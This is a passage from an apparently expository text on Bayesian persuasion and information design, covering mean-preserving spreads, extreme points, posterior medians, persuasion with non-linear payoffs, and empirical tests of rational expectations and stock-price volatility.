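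Liang proves the theorem for finitely many states and messages. The averaging argument for estimates also applies to whole beliefs, so if one signal is a garbling of another, the original signal's beliefs are a mean-preserving spread of the garbled signal's. The best expected payoff is convex in the belief because it is a maximum over actions of payoffs that are linear in the belief, so a spread cannot lower its expected value.

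If one signal is at least as useful as another in every decision problem, the worse signal is a garbling of the better one. The action probabilities that a person can achieve in each state by responding to a signal form a convex set. If the worse signal allowed a pattern of action probabilities that the better one did not, a plane would separate that pattern from the better signal's set. The plane's slopes would define payoffs for which the worse signal does strictly better, a contradiction. So every pattern available under the worse signal is also available under the better one. If the actions are the worse signal's messages, a person with the better signal can therefore choose them with the same probabilities in each state as the worse signal sends them, so the worse signal is a garbling of the better one.

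The theorem compares two signals used separately and does not determine their combined value. Suppose the state is normal with variance 1, and two instruments add normal noise with variances 1 and 2. The first instrument ranks above the second. If their errors are independent, someone who has read the first instrument still learns from the second. However, if the second error is the first error plus further independent noise, the second reading adds no information to the first.

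With two states, a belief is a single number, so comparing the areas under the distribution functions of beliefs is enough to rank information structures. A belief over three states has two free coordinates, so ranking information structures requires checking whether one distribution of beliefs is a mean-preserving spread of another in a plane.

### When the state is several numbers

The same problem arises when the state consists of several numbers, such as the shares of demand for different products, and the receiver cares about the expected value of each. The feasibility theorem still holds, because Strassen's theorem covers any number of dimensions. But *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* points out that there is no analogue of the comparison of I_G with I_F.

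When the state is a single number, it is enough to check the kinked functions max(x − k, 0). When the state is several numbers, we can run the same test on every weighted sum of them. Every feasible distribution of posterior means passes, because any signal about the whole state is also a signal about each weighted sum, but some infeasible distributions pass too.

Suppose three products share a market. Each product takes all the demand with probability 1/6, and the three split it evenly with probability 1/2. The candidate estimates of their shares are (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), each with probability 1/3. The shares and the estimates both have mean (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The first product's share is 0, 1/3 or 1 with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, while its estimate is 0 or 1/2 with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The areas under the two distribution functions are equal up to 1/3,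 where both reach 1/9, and the estimate's area is never larger after that, so the first product's estimate passes the test. Every other weighted sum of the shares passes too.

But the candidate is infeasible. Each estimate puts some product's share at 0, and since shares are never negative, the receiver would always have to be certain that some share is 0, which is impossible because half the time all three shares are 1/3.

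A decision with three options reveals the problem. An investor bets against one product and earns 1 minus three times its share. With the candidate estimates, the investor could always pick a product with an expected share of 0 and earn 1. An investor who knows the state earns 1 when a single product has all the demand and 0 when the split is even, for an average of only 1/2. The investor's choice among three bets, unlike the firm's choice between plants, does not break up into yes-or-no decisions, so checking every yes-or-no decision misses the problem.

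One can therefore test a candidate either by checking it against all convex functions or by looking for a coupling. With finitely many states and estimates, the linear program from Armbruster's proof still works. The average state given each message must equal that message's estimate, which in n dimensions takes n equations per message instead of one. The program finds either a signal that produces the candidate or a convex function, like the investor's payoff, that shows no such signal exists.

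### Extreme points in several dimensions

Kleiner and colleagues study fusions, another name for mean-preserving contractions, of priors that have a density on a convex region. They prove that an extreme point with finitely many estimates divides the region into convex pieces. States in each piece lead only to estimates in that piece, and those estimates are *affinely independent*, meaning that none is a weighted combination of the others with weights, possibly negative, that add up to 1. A piece can therefore contain at most two estimates on a line, three in a plane (not all on one straight line), and n + 1 in n dimensions. If a piece contained more, the sender could move probability among its estimates without changing their mean, as with three estimates on a line.

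On a line with a continuous prior, every extreme point is the only best choice for some sender with a continuous payoff. Kleiner and colleagues show that this can fail in the plane, at least for payoffs with bounded slope. In one of their examples, the state is uniform on a rectangle 2 wide and 1 high. The receiver learns whether the state is in the left or right half and, if it is in the left half, whether it is in the lower or upper part. States in the lower part all lead to the estimate at its center, (0.5, 0.25), and those in the upper part lead to (0.5, 0.7) or (0.5, 0.8) equally often.

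This distribution is extreme, but it is never the only best choice for a sender with a bounded-slope payoff. The price function must be linear on each of the three pieces. The prices in the two left pieces agree along their shared horizontal border. Along the vertical border, both must match the price in the right half, which is a single straight line there. The two linear functions therefore agree along two crossing lines, so they are identical and the price is linear across the whole left half. The sender then loses nothing by moving a little probability from the estimates (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.8) to (0.5, 0.7), in proportions that keep the mean. The new distribution is feasible because it is a contraction of the old one.

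Kleiner and colleagues show that the pieces on which a price function is linear therefore form a *power diagram*. Each piece has a weight and a fixed point, called a site. A state belongs to the piece for which the squared distance from the state to the site, minus the weight, is smallest. If the pieces of a feasible distribution form a power diagram and the estimates in each piece are affinely independent, the distribution is the only best choice for some sender with a bounded-slope payoff.

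They also consider a person who can store information in only K categories and later acts on the average state in the category. For any assignment of states to K categories, including a random one, they find a division of the region into at most K convex pieces whose averages are at least as spread out. Some division into convex pieces is therefore an optimal use of limited memory.

### Why boundaries matter

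*Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* allows infinitely many estimates and more general priors. It uses a result from martingale theory to divide the state space into cells. Every signal that produces a given distribution of estimates keeps the states behind each estimate in the closure of the same cell. A cell can be a region, a line segment or a single point, and there can be uncountably many segments.

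If the prior gives zero probability to the union of the cells' boundaries, a feasible distribution is extreme exactly when the estimates in almost every cell are affinely independent. A cell that is a segment can then contain at most two estimates, and if a cell is a single point, the signal reveals that state.

The condition on boundaries is necessary. Suppose the state equals each of the four midpoints of the sides of a unit square with probability 1/5, and is otherwise uniform on the square. A candidate distribution of estimates puts probability 3/5 on the center and 1/10 on each midpoint. The inside of the square is one cell and each midpoint is its own cell. Each cell contains a single estimate, so the estimates in every cell are affinely independent. But the candidate is not extreme, because it is an even mixture of two feasible distributions, one from revealing nothing and the other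 from revealing the midpoints and pooling all other states. The midpoints have positive probability and lie on the boundary of the large cell, so the sender can choose how often to reveal them instead of pooling them with the inside.

If the prior has a density, boundaries cause no trouble on a line, where there are only countably many intervals. They also cause no trouble in a plane, provided that the combined boundary is measurable. For three dimensions, the paper cites Larman's (1971) collection of disjoint line segments whose endpoints alone have positive volume. It is an open question whether a signal can produce such a division.

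### A best signal with infinitely many messages

The limit of n + 1 estimates applies to each cell, and the number of cells can be infinite. *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion* shows this with a platform that recommends products. Each product has a value v to the consumer and earns the platform a commission c if the consumer buys it, where v and c are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The consumer's cost of buying is also uniform on [0, 1], and the consumer buys if this cost is below the expected value. After a message with estimates x₁ for the value and x₂ for the commission, the consumer buys with probability x₁, so the platform expects to earn x₁x₂.

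The platform earns 1/4 on average whether it reveals everything or nothing. The best signal reveals only the sum v + c. By symmetry, both estimates are then half the sum, so the platform earns (v + c)²/4, which averages 7/24, or about 0.292.

The proof takes two lines. For any signal with estimates M₁ and M₂,

M₁M₂ = (M₁ + M₂)²/4 − (M₁ − M₂)²/4 ≤ (M₁ + M₂)²/4,

and since M₁ + M₂ is the estimate of v + c, Jensen's inequality gives E[(M₁ + M₂)²] ≤ E[(v + c)²]. No signal can therefore earn more than 7/24. Equality requires the two estimates always to be equal and the message to reveal the sum exactly, so every optimal signal leads to the same distribution of estimates.

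The price function is (x₁ + x₂)²/4, which is convex and constant along each segment where v + c is fixed. The signal pools the states on each segment into one estimate at its midpoint, and these estimates fill the diagonal of the square. A signal with finitely many messages always earns less, though not necessarily much less. For example, reporting only whether v + c is above 1 gives estimates of (1/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 2/3) and earns 5/18, or about 0.278.

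The platform gains by grouping products that consumers like but that pay it little with products that pay it well but are worth less to consumers. The products consumers like make the recommendation credible for the others. Optimal signals can still differ in what else they reveal. For example, the platform could also announce the size of the gap between v and c without saying which is larger, and the estimates would not change.

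### Medians and other quantiles

A forecaster who loses |a − θ| instead of (a − θ)² chooses the median of the posterior belief, not the mean. The set of feasible distributions of medians has a simpler description than the set for means. If the state has a continuous distribution function F, a distribution H of posterior medians is feasible exactly when

max(2F(x) − 1, 0) ≤ H(x) ≤ min(2F(x), 1) for every x.

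Yang and Zentefis (2024), in *Monotone Function Intervals*, derived the result for general quantiles by finding the extreme points of the set of increasing functions between two bounds. Kolotilin and Wolitzky (2024), in *Distributions of Posterior Quantiles via Matching*, gave a shorter proof that uses a single signal.

The condition for posterior medians compares distribution functions directly, whereas the condition for posterior means compares the areas under them. One distribution *first-order stochastically dominates* another if its distribution function is nowhere higher, in which case everyone who prefers more to less prefers it. A distribution of posterior medians is feasible exactly when it lies between a worst and a best distribution in this order. If the state is uniform on [0, 1], the worst is uniform on [0, 1/2] and the best is uniform on [1/2, 1].

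The bounds are necessary because whenever the median is at most x, the state is at most x with probability at least 1/2. If the median is at most x with probability h, the state is at most x with probability at least h/2, so h cannot exceed 2F(x). The same argument for high states gives the lower bound.

A single signal can produce every distribution of posterior medians between the bounds. With a uniform state, the receiver learns only that the state is either θ or θ + 1/2. The two are equally likely, so every number from θ to θ + 1/2 is a median. Given a target distribution H between the bounds, H⁻¹(2θ) lies in this interval, so the receiver can choose it as the median. Since 2θ is uniform on [0, 1], the chosen medians have distribution H.

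A signal that pairs θ with 1 − θ also reaches the two bounds, but it cannot make the median 1/4 or 3/4 with probability 1/2 each. When it reveals that the state is 0.4 or 0.6, for instance, only numbers from 0.4 to 0.6 are medians. Kolotilin and Wolitzky prove that pairing states 1/2 apart is the only way to produce every feasible distribution with one signal. A designer who must choose a signal before learning their own objective, but can pick among the medians afterward, therefore never regrets choosing this one.

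The argument assumes the receiver is willing to choose any median, but a small change to the signal removes the tie. Suppose the signal reveals each state below 1/2 with probability 2% and otherwise names the pair. After a pair, the higher state is slightly more likely than the lower one, so it is the only median, and the median is above 1/2 with probability 99%.

Posterior medians can thus be above 1/2 almost always, even though posterior means must average 1/2. Kolotilin and Wolitzky connect this to studies of overconfidence. If abilities are uniform, a signal like this one can put almost everyone's median estimate of their own ability in the top half even when they apply Bayes' rule correctly, so such estimates need not mean that people overrate themselves.

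The result also applies to drawing electoral districts. Voters take the place of states, and districts take the place of posterior beliefs. Because every voter belongs to one district and districts have equal populations, the districts must average to the whole electorate. If each voter's choice is certain, a party wins a district when the district's median voter supports it. A party with 30% of the voters can then win almost 60% of the districts by making up just over half of the voters in each district it wins. The other voters in those districts can be anyone, because the median does not depend on how strongly they oppose the party.

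Finding the best distribution of medians is also easier than finding the best distribution of means, because the sender can pick the best median in the interval for each pair. For example, a sender who wants the median as close as possible to 0.7 gets exactly 0.7 when θ is at least 0.2, which happens 60% of the time, and θ + 1/2 otherwise.

For the q-quantile, the bounds become max{0, (F(x) − q)/(1 − q)} and min{1, F(x)/q}. When individual votes are partly random, the result in a district depends on a statistic between the median and the mean. Kolotilin and Wolitzky wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether a comparable test exists for such statistics.

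### When payoffs are not linear in the state

Even if the receiver's action depends only on the posterior mean, the distribution of posterior means may not determine the sender's payoff when that payoff also depends on the state. Suppose the state θ is uniform on [0, 1], and the signals "low" and "high" give posterior means of 1/3 and 2/3. A buyer buys only after "high", and the seller earns θ² on each sale. The seller earns 0.267 on average if states between 1/12 and 7/12 lead to "low" and the rest lead to "high". The average is 0.259 if states below 2/3 lead to "low" with probability 3/4 and all other cases lead to "high", and 0.250 if the probability of "high" equals the state.

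In *Persuasion and Matching*, Kolotilin and colleagues study a more general problem in which both sides' payoffs can be non-linear. The receiver chooses a number y, and for every belief the receiver's expected payoff rises up to a single best y and then falls. They prove that any signal can be replaced by one in which each message leaves at most two states possible, without changing the probability of each action in any state.

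At the receiver's best action y, the expected gain from raising y slightly is zero. This condition is a single equation that is linear in the probabilities of the states, so any belief that satisfies it is a mixture of beliefs that also satisfy it and involve at most two states each. For example, suppose the receiver chooses the mean and the states 0, 1/2 and 1 are equally likely. The sender can split this belief into certainty that the state is 1/2 and a belief that gives 0 and 1 equal probability. The receiver chooses 1/2 under each of these beliefs.

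The same step applies to the receiver who accepts at 0.7. The sender can name a pair of states that average 0.7, such as 0.4 and 1 or 0.6 and 0.8, instead of pooling all the states above 0.4. The receiver learns much more about the state but still accepts 60% of the time.

The result can fail if the receiver's payoff does not have a single peak. In one of the paper's examples, the sender has three castles, one of them undefended, and the receiver can attack two. With no information, the receiver finds the undefended castle two-thirds of the time. Any message that narrows the possibilities to two castles lets the receiver win for certain, so the sender has to leave all three possible.

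For most payoffs, a signal that pools three states in one message is strictly worse than the best signal. Suppose a message pools a low state with two higher ones. The sender can split it into two messages that lead to the same action, each pooling the low state with one of the higher ones. Moving a little of the low state's probability from one message to the other raises the action after the first and lowers it after the second. Unless the effects on the sender's payoff cancel exactly, either this change or its reverse increases that payoff. When payoffs are linear in the state, the effects always cancel, which is why the sender in the threshold example could pool a whole interval.

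For the same reason, Kolotilin and colleagues find that revealing nothing is almost never optimal when there are three or more states, even if the sender and the receiver always want to move the action in opposite directions. Suppose the platform's products have value 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability, and it earns a commission of 1 on the worst and the best products and nothing on the middle one. It earns 1/3 on average whether it reveals nothing or everything. If it reports only whether the product is the best one, it earns 5/12. The best product brings in 1/3, and the other two, which consumers buy a quarter of the time, bring in another 1/12.

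The sender still has to decide which states to pair and how high an action each pair should lead to. When the receiver chooses the mean, the answer depends on how the sender's gain from a higher action varies with the state. Suppose this gain is a convex function of the state, and a message that pools two extreme states leads to a lower action than a message sent in some state between them. The sender can then swap a little probability between the two messages, moving the extreme states to the higher action and the middle state to the lower one, in proportions that keep both means, and therefore both actions, the same. Because the gain is convex, the sender gains at least as much from moving the extreme states as it loses from moving the middle one.

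With such payoffs, some optimal signal therefore induces an action for pairs of extreme states that is at least as high as the action for the states between them. Kolotilin and colleagues recognize this pattern in Goldstein and Leitner's model of bank stress tests. The regulator in that model pools the weakest banks it wants funded with the strongest banks, then slightly less weak banks with slightly less strong ones, and the most extreme pairs receive the most funding.

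## Can the condition be checked on real data?

The tests so far require knowing both the prior and the candidate distribution, but surveys can supply samples of each. If people forecast their own earnings and use their information correctly, each forecast is a posterior mean, and their later earnings are the state. Outcomes are then a mean-preserving spread of forecasts. An economist can check this by comparing samples of the two, even if the samples contain different people.

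### Forecasts from one sample, outcomes from another

People have *rational expectations* if their forecasts equal the expected outcome given what they know. D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel (2021), in *Rationalizing rational expectations*, study a researcher who has both samples but cannot match them. They use Strassen's theorem to prove that a group with rational expectations could have produced both distributions exactly when the two means are equal and, for every y,

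E[max(y − outcome, 0)] ≥ E[max(y − forecast, 0)].

These are the integral conditions written as average shortfalls, and a sample average estimates each side. The result requires no assumptions about what people know, which may differ from person to person.

Sampling error can make the inequality fail at some y even when it holds in the population. The test therefore finds the largest violation relative to its sampling error over a grid of 100 values of y, and adds a penalty for any difference in means. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues redraw samples from their data 5,000 times to estimate how large a violation could arise by chance.

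One application of the test uses the Survey of Consumer Expectations, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York runs. In March and July 2015, workers stated what they expected their annual earnings to be in four months. In July and November, workers reported their current annual earnings. This gives 1,565 forecasts, averaging $50,592, and 1,428 outcomes, averaging $52,354. The table shows p-values, the probability of a violation at least as large as the one observed if expectations were rational. The last column uses only people who answered both questions.

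| Group | Equal means | Integral conditions | Matched answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.23 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Women | 0.13 | below 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Men | 0.48 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| College degree | 0.96 | 0.129 | 0.060 |
| No college degree | 0.04 | 0.015 | 0.044 |
| Up to 6 months in the job | 0.24 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| More than 6 months in the job | 0.81 | 0.074 | 0.001 |

On average, people were nearly right about their earnings, but the integral conditions reject rational expectations for the sample as a whole. They also reject it separately for white and minority respondents, and for people with high and low scores on a short numeracy test. Men, college graduates and people settled in their jobs pass at the 5% level. Each of these three groups is larger than its counterpart, so small samples do not explain why they pass.

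Rational forecasts should vary no more than outcomes, but the standard deviation was $40,889 for forecasts and $38,634 for outcomes. A test that compared only the variances still did not reject rationality for any group. The integral conditions can detect violations that a comparison of variances misses, as with the estimates of 0.22 and 0.78 under the uniform prior.

### What a pass shows

A pass means only that some rational group could have produced the distributions of forecasts and outcomes. Suppose outcomes are uniform on [0,1], half the people forecast 1/4, and half forecast 3/4. These distributions pass because a signal of whether the outcome is above 1/2 would produce these forecasts. But the distributions would be the same if everyone who forecast 1/4 ended up above 1/2 and everyone who forecast 3/4 ended up below it. Detecting that the forecasts were backwards would require data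 that match each person's forecast to their outcome.

Less extreme mistakes can also go unnoticed. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues simulate people who overreact, so that when a forecast is higher by 1, the outcome is higher by only ρ on average. Matching each person's forecast to their outcome can reveal any ρ below 1. With unlimited data, the integral conditions detect overreaction only if ρ is below about 0.62, and a comparison of variances detects it only if ρ is below 0.445. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as having a job next year, the integral conditions reduce to a comparison of means.

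Shocks that affect everyone create a different problem, because even rational forecasts will be too high on average if a recession begins after people make them. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues therefore allow a common shock to multiply everyone's earnings by the same factor. They estimate this factor as the ratio of mean actual earnings to mean forecast earnings, which is about 1.03 here, and divide actual earnings by it before testing the inequalities. The means then agree by construction, so the test can no longer detect general optimism or pessimism. The approach requires the shock to have a simple form. D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues prove that no well-behaved test can detect any violation if shocks can affect people in sufficiently flexible ways.

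Noise in reported earnings spreads out the outcomes and makes the test easier to pass, so it can hide irrational forecasts. Noise in reported forecasts makes the test harder to pass, but rational people still pass if that noise is less spread out than the unpredictable part of their earnings plus the noise in reported earnings, provided the errors are independent of the forecasts.

D'Haultfoeuille and colleagues conclude that poor data are unlikely to explain their rejections. That conclusion depends on how much earnings change in four months. If few people's pay changes in that time, the unpredictable part of earnings is small, and rational people could fail the test just because they report their expectations less accurately than their current pay.

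The matched test is more sensitive to noise in stated forecasts. It checks whether outcomes rise one for one with forecasts, and independent noise in the forecasts pushes the slope below 1. Among the 768 people who answered both questions, the slope was 0.954. Rational people would produce the same slope if noise made up 4.6% of the variance of their stated forecasts. The matched test also leaves out people who dropped out of the survey, and they may differ from those who stayed. The unmatched test detects fewer kinds of mistake, but it avoids these two problems and uses more of the data.

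Rejecting rational expectations does not show how far people are from them, so in *Rationalizing Rational Expectations?* D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel also estimate the smallest departure that would fit the data.

### Share prices as forecasts

A much older test uses only the variance. *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?* (Shiller, 1981) examines a model in which a share price is the best forecast of the present value of future dividends, discounted at a constant rate. Let p be the price and p* the present value of the dividends that companies went on to pay. If the model holds, p is the posterior mean of p*, so by the law of total variance the variance of p cannot exceed that of p*.

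Shiller adjusted prices and dividends for inflation and long-run growth. For the Standard and Poor's index from 1871 to 1979, the standard deviation was 50.1 for p and 9.0 for p*. For a version of the Dow Jones average from 1928 to 1979, it was 355.9 for p and 26.8 for p*. Dividends were too steady to justify the price movements. Even in the Great Depression, dividends were well below their long-run path for only a few years.

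One defense of the model is that the discount rate changes over time. If it can change without limit, some sequence of rates fits any prices and the model becomes untestable. Shiller calculated how much the rate would have to vary. For the Standard and Poor's index, the rate's standard deviation would have to be at least 4.4 percentage points, which implies a typical range from about −4% to 13.5% after inflation and growth. He considered this range implausibly wide. He also acknowledged that investors might have feared a collapse in dividends that never came, but thought this explanation could not be tested.

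A second objection is that the series may not be *stationary*, meaning that their mean and variance may change over time. If dividends wander with no tendency to return to a fixed path, neither p nor p* has a fixed variance to estimate. Kleidon (1986), in *Variance Bounds Tests and Stock Price Valuation Models*, argued that p* can look smoother than p on a graph even if the model is correct.

Engel (2004), in *Some New Variance Bounds for Asset Prices*, proves that if the present-value model holds, year-to-year changes in the price p vary at least as much as changes in p*, the present value of the dividends actually paid later. The price jumps when news arrives, but p* doesn't respond to news because it already includes every future dividend. With Shiller's discount factor of 0.954, Engel's formula implies that the standard deviation of the unpredictable part of a yearly change is less than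 a sixth as large for p* as for p.

The survey test compares many people, but the stock market provides only one history. *The Time-Series Variance-Bound Fallacy* argues that this was Kleidon's more fundamental point. The bound applies to the prices that could have occurred on a given date across all possible histories, and need not hold over time within the one history that did occur.

LeRoy and Steigerwald (1995), in *Volatility*, point out two more problems, both statistical. The usual estimate of the variance of p* is too low in short samples. The size of violation that chance can produce also depends on how much investors know, which the model doesn't specify. A cutoff strict enough for every possibility would leave the test with almost no power. The survey test doesn't specify information either, but it treats people's answers as independent draws, so sampling error can be estimated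 from the data.

Tests that do not require stationarity still find that prices move too much. *Dividend Innovations and Stock Price Volatility* (West 1986) compares surprises in the price with surprises in a forecast based on less information than investors have. The variance of the price surprises is up to twenty times its limit, which West attributes more to speculative bubbles than to irrational expectations or changing discount rates. *Cointegration and Tests of Present Value Models* (Campbell and Shiller) also finds evidence against the model in data for 1871 to 1986, but the results are sensitive to the assumed discount rate. A later reappraisal, *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So* (Anghel and Caraiani 2021), also finds excess movement, but less of it.

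### Looking for a sender in someone's choices

Even if a person (the receiver) uses information rationally, someone else (the sender) may have chosen that information to influence them. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (Mensch, 2026) derives a test for this. The analyst knows the prior and the receiver's payoffs, and sees how often the receiver takes each action in each state, but does not know the sender's payoffs or whether there is a sender.

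Any informative signal is consistent with a sender who is indifferent between all outcomes, so Mensch assumes that the sender provides information only if doing so is strictly better than providing none. In the version where only posterior means matter, the sender's payoff from each action is affine in the state.

Suppose the state is 0, 1/2 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A firm does best to build nothing if its estimate is below 0.3, a small plant between 0.3 and 0.7, and a large plant above 0.7. The analyst sees these choices:

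| State | Small plant | Large plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 40% | 60% |

The average state is 0.4 when the firm builds small, which happens 75% of the time, and 0.8 when it builds large. Mensch's first condition is that each action must be best for the receiver at the average state when that action is taken. The firm meets this condition, so its choices are consistent with rational use of some signal.

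The data can't be used to check the second condition, which concerns the sender. If the estimate 0.4 is replaced by estimates of 0.3 and 0.5, equally often, the firm still builds small after both, and the average state for each action is unchanged. Any sender therefore earns the same as before, so if the original signal was optimal, the new one is too.

The new distribution has an integrated function of 0.075 at 1/2, against 0.125 for the prior, and the constraint is slack everywhere between 0 and 1. Its price function must therefore be a straight line that equals the sender's payoff at 0.5, one of the new estimates. Because 0.5 is also the prior mean, the sender would earn just as much by revealing nothing. A sender who gains from persuasion therefore could not have chosen this signal. This rearrangement would not have been possible if the average state for the small plant had been 0.3,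 the lowest estimate at which the firm builds one.

A sender can produce an estimate equal to the prior mean. For example, a sender with the same payoffs as the firm would reveal the state exactly, and the estimate would then equal the prior mean, 1/2, half the time. That signal is optimal because the constraint binds at 1/2, which allows the price function to bend there. Mensch's condition therefore rules out only rearrangements that put some probability on the prior mean and leave the constraint slack everywhere inside the range. Together, the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for some sender to explain the data.

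If the receiver chooses from several menus of actions, all the choices must be consistent with a single sender, and the analyst can also rearrange messages across menus. In one of Mensch's examples, with two states, a persuading sender could have produced the choices from each of three menus taken separately, but no single persuading sender could have produced all three sets of choices.

To run the test, an analyst must know the true state, the prior and the receiver's preferences, and must see many choices from the same menu by people with the same preferences. Laboratory experiments can provide these data, but Mensch describes applications outside the laboratory as extremely limited. He suggests that a news website might supply suitable data if researchers could track which stories it covers, where it places them and what readers click on.

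Real choices also contain mistakes, so an applied test would have to allow for error. The analyst cannot use unmatched samples like those in the earnings study. Existing methods that use only the separate distributions of actions and states can test whether people use their information rationally, but not whether a sender chose that information. Mensch leaves open how to test for a sender's choice with such data.
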